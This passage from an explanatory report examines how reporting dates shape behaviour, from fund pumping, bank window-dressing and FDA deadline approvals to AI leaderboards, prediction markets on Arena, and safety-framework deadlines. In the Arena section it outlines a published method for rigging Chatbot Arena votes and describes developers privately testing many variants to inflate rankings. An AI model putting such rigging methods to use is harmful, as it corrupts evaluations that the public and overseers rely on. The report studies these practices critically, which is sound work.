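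Patel and Sarkissian argue that teams pump less because colleagues watch each other and each gains less from cheating when they share the reward. Among the best performers, part of the difference may instead arise because investors reward a top rank less when a team runs the fund. But teams also pumped less among average and poor performers, where the rewards were similar for teams and single managers.

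### Banks that shrink at year-end

Banks care about the last day of their financial year for a different reason. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks on how much damage their failure could do to the world's financial system. A bank with a higher score must fund itself with more capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Much of the score depends on the bank's size and activity on that last day.

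The scores fall into bands. A bank with 130 to 229 points needs extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets. At 230 points this rises to 1.5%. A bank that expects to score 232 can therefore avoid the extra half a percentage point by shrinking slightly for one day.

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) tests whether banks do this, using quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 countries and regions from 2010 to 2022. The Committee published it as a working paper, but the views are the researchers' own. The paper looks mainly at derivatives that banks trade directly with each other and with clients. It measures them by notional amount, the sum used to calculate the payments, which is usually much larger than the money at risk.

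From 2016, when the extra capital requirements began to take effect, the average bank's derivatives were 9% lower at year-end than in the quarters before and after. The fall was 14% among banks that trade heavily in financial markets, and 22% among the ten of these that were bound by the global requirement and usually just below a threshold.

A seasonal lull or other rules that use year-end figures could explain some of this. To account for these possibilities, Naylor and colleagues compared 15 banks that were usually up to 40 points below a threshold with 55 that were above one or further away. Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the cuts by banks just below a threshold grew to more than 20% in 2019, while the other group's cuts hardly changed.

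After allowing for size, type of business, capital and country, the researchers estimated that the rule added 8 percentage points to the cuts by banks just below a threshold. This is about €30 trillion, or around half of the year-end fall. They estimated that this was 5% of all such derivatives worldwide, while a later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, gives 3–5%.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The paper gives this formula for the fall:

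100 × [(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] / [0.5 × (Q3 + Q1)]

Q3, Q4 and Q1 are a bank's derivatives at the end of the third quarter, the fourth quarter and the first quarter of the next year. If Q3 and Q1 are 100 and Q4 is 91, the formula gives a fall of 18%, although the real fall is 9%. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the real falls are all half as large as the text states, and so is the €30 trillion figure. The gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant in 2020 and 2021. For repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities, the estimated effect was 13 percentage points but only marginally significant.

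Still, this is stronger evidence of cause than most of the work on funds, because every bank faced a year-end but the cuts grew only among banks that stood to gain from the new rule. Naylor and colleagues also cite research comparing banks in the European Union, which could measure their borrowing on the last day of the quarter, with banks in some other countries, which had to use a daily average. The EU banks withdrew significantly more from the repo market at quarter-end.

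The cuts may make it harder for clients to trade around the end of the year and may make prices swing more. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) describes the practice as "unacceptable", and the Committee has consulted on using averages over the year instead of year-end figures.

### Discounts to close a sale in time

Companies can adjust their accounts for a reporting date. For example, a firm has some choice about when to record that old stock has lost value, so it can delay the loss until the next quarter. Its sales staff can also change the underlying business.

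*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a leading seller of business software that paid accelerating commissions, whose rate rose as a salesperson sold more. For example, a salesperson might earn 2% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% on anything above that. Suppose they have already sold $1 million this quarter, and a customer is willing to pay $500,000 next quarter. If they wait, the sale will be their first of the new quarter and earn them 2%, or $10,000. If they offer a 20% discount to sign now, they will earn 10% of $400,000, or $40,000, and the company will receive $100,000 less.

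The company's salespeople similarly agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would benefit them personally, and this mispricing cost the company 6–8% of its revenue. Larkin found that a deliberate policy of charging customers different prices did not explain the result.

Of these cases, the discounts are the most like cutting a safety test, because the salesperson gains from meeting the date and someone else bears most of the loss. But the loss from a missed flaw in an AI model is uncertain and comes later, while the loss from a discount is known when the customer signs.

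### How far the comparison with AI goes

Pumping mostly changes how a fund looks, because its return falls back within a day or so. A bank's year-end cut is also temporary, but it affects real contracts and clients. A software discount permanently changes what a customer pays. Similarly, an AI developer that tunes a model for votes mainly improves the model's score, but one that cuts testing changes the risk to the public.

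In the fund evidence, institutions delayed sales more readily than they made extra purchases, which supports the idea that people try the easiest response first. Larkin's evidence on salespeople shows that this restraint weakens when others bear the losses, and outsiders might bear most of the harm from a flawed AI model.

An AI ranking with a snapshot date is like a fund ranking in that everyone knows the date in advance, small differences can decide who comes first, and outsiders see the result more easily than the work behind it. If the rewards are also concentrated at the top, the leading developers are the most likely to respond to the date.

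A fund manager can act in the last half-hour, but a new AI model needs time to collect votes, so any rushed releases would come a week or more before the snapshot date. A rushed release would also be harder to reverse. A bank can rebuild its business in January, whereas a developer that withdraws a model after launch disappoints customers and attracts bad publicity. This difficulty should make developers more reluctant to release early than banks are to shrink for a day, but it also means that a hasty release can do more damage.

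Developers' rewards are also less definite. A bank can look up how much capital it will save, and a salesperson can calculate a commission, but no contract sets the value of first place on a leaderboard. If the reward for ranking highly is vague or small, a date could have a much weaker effect than in Larkin's study. But the law may restrain developers less than fund managers, since pumping is illegal and releasing a model in time for a ranking is not in itself an offence.

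Competition also complicates the comparison, because AI developers often launch models within days of each other, whether or not a ranking date is near. A rival fund's good year may make a manager more eager to pump, but it does not explain why prices jump on the last day of a quarter and fall the next morning. There are also far fewer AI releases than daily fund returns. Kim could detect an effect of about a hundredth of a percentage point, but with a few dozen model launches, one could detect only a large shift in timing.

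## What deadlines do to the quality of safety checks

Drug regulators check whether products are dangerous, unlike the funds, banks and sales staff that change what they do when a reporting date is near. Regulators also work to deadlines, and the dangers they miss often come to light later, so researchers can test whether hurried reviews let through more unsafe drugs.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. The company has typically spent five to ten years testing the drug on people, and its application can run to 100,000 pages. The FDA's reviewers decide whether to approve the drug, at what dose, for which illnesses and with what warnings. As Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) point out in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a reviewer in a hurry might approve a drug that is too dangerous, or approve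 a useful drug at an unsafe dose or without a warning that it reacts badly with another medicine.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return required it to review nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments or have no satisfactory alternative. For other drugs it was 12 months, which Congress cut to ten in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). Once a review was late, it could no longer count towards the target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry.

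### Approvals just before the legal deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. They estimated how likely the agency was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. With a six-month deadline in force, approval of a priority drug was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadline existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

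For other drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and in month 10 under the 10-month deadline, although the fall after month 10 was small enough to be due to chance. The peak's shift with the deadline is good evidence that the deadline caused it.

The ongoing dispute over whether the deadline also made drugs less safe began in 2008 with *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They found that 14% of the drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, a prominent label warning of serious danger, compared with 3% of the others.

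The FDA said the data contained errors, and Carpenter published corrected figures a few months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new rates as 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing many too.

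The correction cut the ratio between the two rates from almost five to three, but the difference between them hardly changed. These percentages represent only about 13 drugs near a deadline and 11 others. If four of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been 11% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The whole result therefore depended on the handful of disputed records.

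Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using data on 337 drugs. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, how many drugs for it already existed, the company's experience, the year and whether the drug had priority. Drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. The standard errors in the paper imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the effects could be small or very large. The drugs approved near a deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts.

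*Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), a study by FDA officials, found instead that how close to its deadline the agency had approved a drug did not predict whether the drug later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, as Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Officials*. The study used an internal database of 219 drugs that companies had submitted from late November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 of these drugs had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new black-box warnings. One of the officials, the economist Clark Nardinelli, had also written the agency's reply to the 2008 study.

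Priority drugs, however, were 3.51 times as likely as others to receive a new black-box warning. Doctors accept more risk from a drug for a serious illness, so this does not show that the shorter reviews were worse. Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers could not have discerned the later problems and so might not have been able to avoid them, but this goes further than their evidence. They tested facts that are easy to count, such as the number of patients in a trial, and a reviewer with more time might notice something else in the data. With so few withdrawals and warnings, they could also have missed a moderate effect of the deadline.

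Two months later, a separate team again found a link. Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010, 23.6% of them near a deadline (Healio, 2017). Brennan (2017) reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that safety problems were significantly more frequent among these near-deadline approvals. Downing's team followed the drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted 123 problems. Only three were withdrawals, while 61 were black-box warnings and 59 were FDA safety communications, which Schick and colleagues had not counted. Downing's team also included biologics (medicines made from living organisms), which had more problems than other drugs and which the FDA officials had left out. These choices might explain why the two teams disagreed.

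The link may exist partly because difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more dangerous. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because the drugs that missed their deadlines would then be the most dangerous, and they are in the comparison group.

There is strong evidence that legal deadlines change when the FDA approves drugs. The deadlines more likely than not also let through some additional safety problems, because two separate teams found a link after allowing for other differences between drugs. But the original study's almost fivefold difference was too high, and the FDA's negative result makes even a threefold difference uncertain.

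There is also some evidence of how the harm might arise. In a 2003 survey by the US health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time at the end of a review, when the agency settles the wording of the label and consults outside experts on advisory committees. Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA consulted these committees significantly less often on drugs that faced a deadline. It also seemed to consult them less on drugs approved just before the deadline, but this result was significant in only one of two models. External evaluators also come late in the process of AI testing.

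### Approvals in December

Under the 1992 law, each drug's deadline depends on when the company applies, whereas a ranking date is the same for everyone. Cohen and colleagues studied dates that are also shared, namely the ends of months and years and the weeks before national holidays.

None of the drug agencies in the study appears to have a calendar-year quota. The FDA publicizes how many drugs it approves when it asks Congress for money, but it counts them by a financial year that ends in September. Even so, 15.1% of 3,312 US approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, compared with the 8.3% a month that an even spread would produce. In the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea, the figure was 21.1% of 4,871 approvals. The dates outside the US are when a drug was first registered or launched. Companies have some control over launches, so regulators may not be responsible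 for all of that surge.

US approvals were also 45.5% more common from the 21st of the month onwards than in either of the first two ten-day periods, though that last period is only about 4% longer on average. In the week before Thanksgiving, approvals rose only in the US. In the week before Lunar New Year, they rose in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the US or Europe.

To see whether these drugs were less safe, Cohen and colleagues used reports of adverse effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. They estimated this equation:

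log(1 + A) = a0 + a1·P + controls + error

A is the number of adverse effects reported for a drug. P equals 1 if the agency approved the drug in the period of interest, such as December, and 0 otherwise. The controls compare drugs for the same disease from the same year. A value of 0.207 for a1, the US result for December, means about 23% more reports for drugs approved in that month. The table converts the other estimates in the same way. An asterisk marks marginally significant results, meaning chance alone would produce a result this large between 5% and 10% of the time.

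| When the agency approved the drug | US reports | EU reports |
|---|---|---|
| December | +23%* | +18% |
| Last part of a month | +24% | +8%* |
| Week before Thanksgiving | +144% | −27%* |

A popular drug attracts more reports because more people take it. When the researchers adjusted for the number of US prescriptions, the December difference grew to about 41%, and the month-end difference was about 19%.

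The researchers also checked whether regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December had not spent unusually long under review, and they were no more likely than others to be chemically unlike earlier drugs or to be the first to act on a particular target in the body. In the US, drugs approved at the end of a month were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to be chemically new, but this difference was only marginally significant and seems too small to explain a fifth more adverse effects.

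Alternatively, companies may time their applications so that weak drugs come up for review in December, when reviewers are busy. Under the FDA's targets, this would mean applying in February for a standard review or in June for a priority one. Cohen and colleagues collected the application dates of 1,890 drugs and worked out when each approval was due. They found no surge of approvals due in December, and drugs due then had slightly fewer adverse effects than others, although the difference could be chance. The additional problems were among drugs that the FDA approved in December, regardless of when their reviews were due.

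This leaves what the researchers call "desk-clearing", in which reviewers hurry to finish their work before a new period begins. Consistent with this, for every 9-percentage-point increase in December's share of the year's approvals, each drug approved that month had about 10% more adverse effects. Reviewers may have been overloaded in those years, or may have felt pressure to raise a low annual total. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because agencies do not publish when they reject drugs.

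Reviewers could also finish pending applications by rejecting them, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that they prefer to approve drugs because people judge an agency by its number of approvals. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and sometimes from patients, whereas harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. In Downing's study, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety problem was 4.2 years, according to Healio.

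US drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year had roughly two-thirds more reports of deaths and of other serious effects, after adjusting for the number of prescriptions. This fits the desk-clearing explanation badly, because Lunar New Year is not a national holiday in the US. But few drugs are approved in any particular week, and the analysis counts a drug once for each disease it treats, so one or two unusually harmful drugs could produce this result or the very large Thanksgiving effect. The findings for December and month-ends are based on many more drugs and deserve more confidence.

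Cohen and colleagues made a rough estimate of the harm. Regulators in the US and EU approve about 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved at another time has about 1,200 reported adverse effects. If each December drug has 20% more, that adds roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6% of US reports involve a death, which implies around 1,400 more deaths for each year's December drugs. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000 deaths. These figures are highly uncertain, since a report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the death, and many adverse effects go unreported.

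The researchers could not measure how much the drugs helped, so it is unclear whether patients are worse off overall. If regulators are normally too cautious, a less strict review could save more people than it harms. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that the legal deadlines may have done more good than harm by getting drugs to patients sooner. But an overly cautious agency would do better to relax its standards all year than only in December, so Cohen and colleagues propose spreading approvals more evenly or re-examining the rushed ones.

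### Injuries and earnings forecasts

Unlike drug reviewers, managers of listed companies have profits to protect. They too face regular deadlines, because investors compare each earnings report with financial analysts' forecasts. In early 2005, eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed the forecast for the previous quarter by one cent a share.

Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel studied whether this pressure makes workplaces less safe, and summarized their findings in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They used US government records of injuries that required medical attention or time off work. Companies that met or just beat their forecasts had roughly 12% higher injury rates than other companies.

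Among companies that only just reached the forecast, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. They were also higher where each worker produced more, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. Caskey and Ozel's comparison group included many thriving companies that beat their forecasts comfortably, so it is less likely that injuries were higher only because business was good and workers were busy.

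The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and where a company did much of its business with governments, which often refuse contracts to companies with poor safety records. In each case, injuries were more costly to the company or harder for managers to ignore, which is consistent with the theory that a deadline does less damage when whoever cuts safety bears more of the consequences.

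The analysts behind the forecasts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow. The association was stronger at companies with weak internal controls or weak unions, and analysts based near a workplace seemed to matter more than distant ones. Managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part.

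The two findings are compatible. A forecast gives managers a number to reach, but analysts who follow a company closely can also ask how it reached that number. Journalists and customers might likewise both pressure AI developers and scrutinize them. They make a high rank valuable, but they could also ask how long a developer tested the model that earned it. If they look only at the rank, they pressure developers to reach it without checking how the model was tested.

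### Papers before a research assessment

The UK government periodically assesses the quality of university research and uses the results to distribute funding. The current system is called the Research Excellence Framework. Each assessment covers work published by a fixed date, so universities have a reason to publish papers before then.

Groen-Xu, Bös and colleagues (2023), in *Short-term incentives of research evaluations*, analysed 3,597,272 publications by UK researchers. Papers published just before an evaluation deadline received substantially fewer citations than others and appeared in journals with lower impact factors, meaning their articles are cited less often. Both trends reversed abruptly after the deadline.

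The deadline is a likely cause of the abrupt reversal, because a gradual change in British research would not produce one on that date. But the reversal does not prove that researchers checked their work less carefully. Suppose that before a deadline, a department publishes its usual ten good papers and five minor ones it would otherwise have held back. The average quality falls, although none of the papers is worse than it would have been. Researchers might also choose quick topics before a deadline and save ambitious ones for afterwards. Groen-Xu and colleagues consider several explanations and conclude that the deadlines probably discourage investment in quality and in long-term topics.

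If AI developers hurried to release several small models that needed less testing before a ranking date, the average testing time for that month might fall even though no developer had cut short the testing of any model. Researchers would have to compare models of similar ability and risk to find out whether a date affects testing.

### From drug regulators to AI developers

The FDA's fees depend on finishing drug reviews on time, but a timely refusal counts as much as an approval, and the agency earns nothing from a drug's sales. An AI developer profits from releasing its model, and if it decides the model is too dangerous to release, it cannot enter it in a ranking. The developer therefore has stronger reasons to hurry than a regulator does, and they all favour release. If deadlines lead to worse checks at an agency whose main purpose is safety, they could well do so at a company that also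 has a product to sell.

However, a developer has more of its own money at stake than a regulator does, which should make it more careful. Higher injury costs seem to have had that effect on some of the companies in Caskey and Ozel's study.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also respond to a problem within hours by changing the safeguards or withdrawing the model, whereas a drug may be on sale for years before anyone recognizes the danger. This speed limits the harm from some rushed releases, but it may also tempt developers to release first and fix problems later. It offers little protection if the first serious misuse does the damage, or if the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

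Losing a week of checks could also matter more for an AI model than for a drug. When the FDA's deadline approaches, years of human trials are already complete, so hurrying can spoil only the review of their results. For a new AI model, the developer's own tests are often the main evidence of safety, and a deadline can cut those tests short.

The drug studies are especially useful for separating the effects of dates from those of rivalry. Approvals peaked in month 12 under one law and in month 10 under the next, and they rise before Thanksgiving in one country and before Lunar New Year in others. A competitor's launch cannot explain these patterns. Dates alone can change when people finish their work, even when no prize depends on them.

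If reviewers rush to finish pending reviews in December even without a quota, AI developers may likewise hurry to finish models before a holiday or the end of a quarter. A group of launches in late June would then look like a response to a June 30 ranking, even if none of the developers cared about it.

Counting harms after release is unlikely to settle how deadlines affect the quality of AI safety checks, and records of testing times are more promising. Researchers had records of more than 300 drugs and official lists of warnings and withdrawals, but still disagreed about the effect of a deadline. There are fewer major AI models, no equally complete register of the harm they do, and often no clear way to trace an injury or a cyberattack to one of them.

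## The fixed dates AI developers face

AI developers face several kinds of fixed dates, and only some come from rankings. How strongly a date influences a developer depends on who reads the result and what the developer loses by being late.

### The TOP500 supercomputer list

The clearest snapshot date in computing is that of the TOP500, a list of the 500 most powerful supercomputers that has appeared twice a year since 1993. Its editors rank machines by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves a large system of equations. For the November 2026 list, owners had to submit new machines by October 24, and finish installing them and send in final Linpack results by November 1 (TOP500, 2026). Journalists with advance copies had to hold their stories until 1 p.m. Central time on November 16, according to TOP500's press notice (2026). An owner who misses the November list has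 to wait until June.

In October 2023, hundreds of people from Argonne National Laboratory, Intel and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were working long hours to raise the Linpack score of Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne in Illinois, its managers told insideHPC (2023). Ti Leggett, the project's deputy director, said everyone was trying to "get a sufficient run" before the ranking cut-off, which was a couple of weeks away. The team building the Frontier supercomputer had made a similar last-minute effort a year earlier.

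Aurora's builders met the date using about half the machine. TOP500 (2023) ranked it second at 585 petaflops (585 thousand trillion calculations per second), behind Frontier at 1,194. On the next list, six months later, Aurora reached 1,012 petaflops using 9,230 of its 10,624 nodes, the separate computers that make up the machine. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne’s Aurora supercomputer breaks exascale barrier* (2024) reported that the installation team was still checking the system and fixing hardware and software faults. TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) called the new score preliminary.

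The date therefore led the builders to measure an unfinished machine, but there is no sign that it made them check it less. Leggett explained that each larger Linpack run also tested the nodes more thoroughly, so preparing for the ranking helped the builders find faults. AI developers get less of this benefit, because collecting votes for a chatbot's answers reveals little about whether the model would help an attacker.

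The editors try to stop owners from building machines just for the list. They exclude any system whose main purpose is a high rank, check a random sample of entries with the owners, and limit how much of a manufacturer's total may come from machines on its own premises. They still accept partly built machines, whereas MLPerf, a benchmark for AI hardware, puts systems not yet on sale in separate categories.

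Supercomputer owners can also ignore the date. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, entered the list in first place in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). A high ranking matters most to laboratories that need public funding and to companies that sell chips. Some AI companies take part (Microsoft's Eagle came third in November 2023), but the list ranks machines, so it gives nobody a reason to release an AI model early.

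### Bets on Arena at the end of the month

Two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, check Arena's leaderboard at a set hour on the last day of each month. Their users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 97 cents implies that traders think the event is about 97% likely.

Both sites use the text leaderboard without "style control", Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers. Their other rules differ (DeFi Rate, *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model*, 2026). The table gives the rules for December 2026 and the volume for October, the latest full month.

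| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| What traders choose | A company | A named model |
| When the site reads Arena on December 31 | Noon, US Eastern time | 10 a.m., US Eastern time |
| How it breaks a tie in rank | Higher score, then alphabetical order | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release |
| Volume in October 2026 | $4.2 million | $97,000 |

A model that takes the lead at 11 a.m. would thus count as the leader on Polymarket but not on Kalshi. Kalshi may also have no contract for the winner. None of its listed models won in July, September or October 2026, and people may be unable to bet by name on a model launched late in the month.

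Polymarket's monthly volume fell from $36.3 million in December 2025 to between $3 million and $5 million in August, September and October 2026, when Google ended Anthropic's run of monthly wins. It had stayed above $10 million until June. Over the 15 months from August 2025, volume came to about $202 million on Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi. These totals overstate what people stood to win, because the same contract can change hands many times. Markets on other days can be tiny. One on the best model on June 20 drew $8,000 from 105 traders, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20?*.

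None of this money goes to the developer that comes first. It may get some extra publicity, but would get most of that by leading Arena on any other day. Only the traders have a direct stake. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) describes Foster McCoy, a day trader who noticed that others were misreading a ranking site after OpenAI released GPT-5. McCoy put $4,500 on Google's Gemini and made $10,000 within hours.

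Traders could also try to change the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested two ways of doing this on about 1.7 million past votes. In the simpler one, a voter works out which anonymous answers come from the favoured model and votes for them. This is slow, because each model appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. The other works because Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between any two models can slightly change a third model's position. The researchers needed only hundreds of carefully chosen votes to improve a model's rank this way. Defences on the live site might have caught some of the votes, but a trader with a large bet would have a motive to try, and could do so without the developer knowing.

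### Staff who bet on their own company

Employees can profit from prediction markets even when their company has nothing to gain. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on sites such as Polymarket, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or disclose the trades.

Other suspicious bets concerned the dates of OpenAI's launches. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions held by 60 accounts, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. In December 2025, four accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that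 OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

Patterns like these suggest inside knowledge but do not prove it. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting informed trading, also lists OpenAI launches among its suspicious episodes. It notes that most research identifies such trades only after the market has paid out.

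The largest case involves Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer whom US prosecutors charged with fraud and money laundering in May 2026. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Spagnuolo used Google's confidential data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. Google put the engineer on leave and told Axios that the information came from marketing material that all its employees could open (*Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the bets were on search trends, so the case has no direct connection with AI rankings.

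None of these episodes shows an employee changing a launch to win a bet. Someone who already knows the date can profit without changing it. But a bet on a launch date could in principle affect testing more directly than a bet on Arena. An employee who bets on a release by December 13 loses the money if a safety fault delays the launch to December 14, and might be the person who has to report the fault. Few people at a large company can hurry or delay a launch, and known winnings from bets on model releases are small compared with their salaries. Employers can address the risk by banning such bets, as OpenAI does.

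### Polishing a ranking entry

A developer can improve its ranking on a given date by choosing what to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and did not have to publish the weaker scores. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the period before it released its Llama 4 models, and 43 including those on the image leaderboard. Google had ten and the start-up Reka had one. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena.

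Testing several variants raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true score plus some luck, and a developer that keeps the highest of N scores tends to keep the luckiest. In symbols, if S1 to SN are the measured scores, the average value of

max(S1, S2, …, SN)

is higher than the average value of any one of them. If luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two identical models will score about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

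Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck easily explains the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers' simulations are a less reliable guide to the size of the gain because the paper's figures contradict each other. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

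Even the smaller real gap would matter among the closely matched models at the top. But a lucky score moves back towards the true one as more votes arrive, so on a rolling leaderboard the developer benefits only temporarily. If a snapshot is taken in the first few days, the lucky score becomes the recorded result.

Developers can also train on the requests and votes they collect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that closely tracks Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The same data had limited benefits on other tasks.

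When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 and second place on Arena. An "experimental" version tuned for conversation had earned those results, not the version that people could download. Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also added the public version, which ranked 32nd.

Arena rejected the broader charge of bias that Singh and colleagues made a few weeks later, replying that companies were free to choose how many variants to test and that it published a score only for the model a company released. This fairly answers part of the criticism, because if Arena scores the released model on new votes, any luck in the test scores disappears and the remaining lead reflects what voters prefer. But voters may prefer a friendlier or longer answer to a more accurate one, and a company that tests 27 variants has more chances to find a model they favor for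 those reasons.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena still lets developers withdraw unreleased variants, but it requires any model scored before release to match the released version, which addresses the problem with Llama 4.

The danger for safety testing is that the developer chooses its final version late. Singh and colleagues note that developers often have several good candidates and may choose the one with a clear lead on Arena. External evaluators who have already started testing another candidate must then repeat some of their work or rely on results from a model the public will not use.

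Rivalry can explain much of this polishing without any fixed date. In November 2024, Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th and Google again on the 21st. None of these dates was near the end of the month. Singh and colleagues think such quick changes are a sign that companies had several variants ready.

### Safety scorecards and the Paris summit

Some fixed dates give developers a reason to publish more about safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, produces the AI Safety Index. Independent experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessment and plans for controlling advanced systems. The institute collects public documents and sends the companies a questionnaire, then stops taking evidence some weeks before it publishes the index. The highest grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+.

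The cut-off for that edition was November 8, 2025. Within the next three weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, xAI released Grok 4.1, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, all too late to affect the grades. A company that had done too little testing on one of these models would have kept its grade until the next edition. There is no evidence that any of the companies timed its launch around the cut-off, and the launches came so close together that competition is the simpler explanation.

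A company has a clearer reason to publish a policy or test results before the cut-off than to delay a model until after it, because publishing might raise its grade and a delay would lose it sales. But the grade is a weak reward, since few customers choose a chatbot by it, and a company can improve its documents without doing more testing.

Governments set a more demanding date at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI companies, and others that joined later, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. In such a framework, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs.

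Several others waited until the last week. Meta published its framework on February 3, Google DeepMind issued a revised version of its own on February 4, Microsoft published on February 8, and Amazon and xAI published on February 10 itself. This is good evidence that a shared date can change when AI developers act, because the companies had nine months to publish and no product launch explains why so many chose the same week.

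METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by March 2025 had published the frameworks they promised. The frameworks varied in scope. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but set no thresholds for a model escaping human control. xAI's was a draft of about eight pages that applied only to future models, and the company promised to revise it within three months. xAI missed that second deadline, which fell in May and was not tied to a summit, and published the finished version in August.

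xAI's case suggests that an audience matters as much as a date. It also shows how a company can meet a deadline on paper while leaving the difficult part for later.

### The start of the EU's rules

On August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. These companies must document how each model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks. Models already on the EU market by that date had until August 2, 2027 to comply, so developers had a reason to launch before the duties began.

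The largest developers do not seem to have rushed to beat the deadline. OpenAI released two open models on August 5 and GPT-5 on August 7, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5. Either company could have gained two years by launching a week earlier. Some models did launch before the deadline, including xAI's Grok 4 on July 9 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 on July 11, but a developer trying to beat it had no need to launch three weeks early. With so few launches, a small effect could still go unnoticed.

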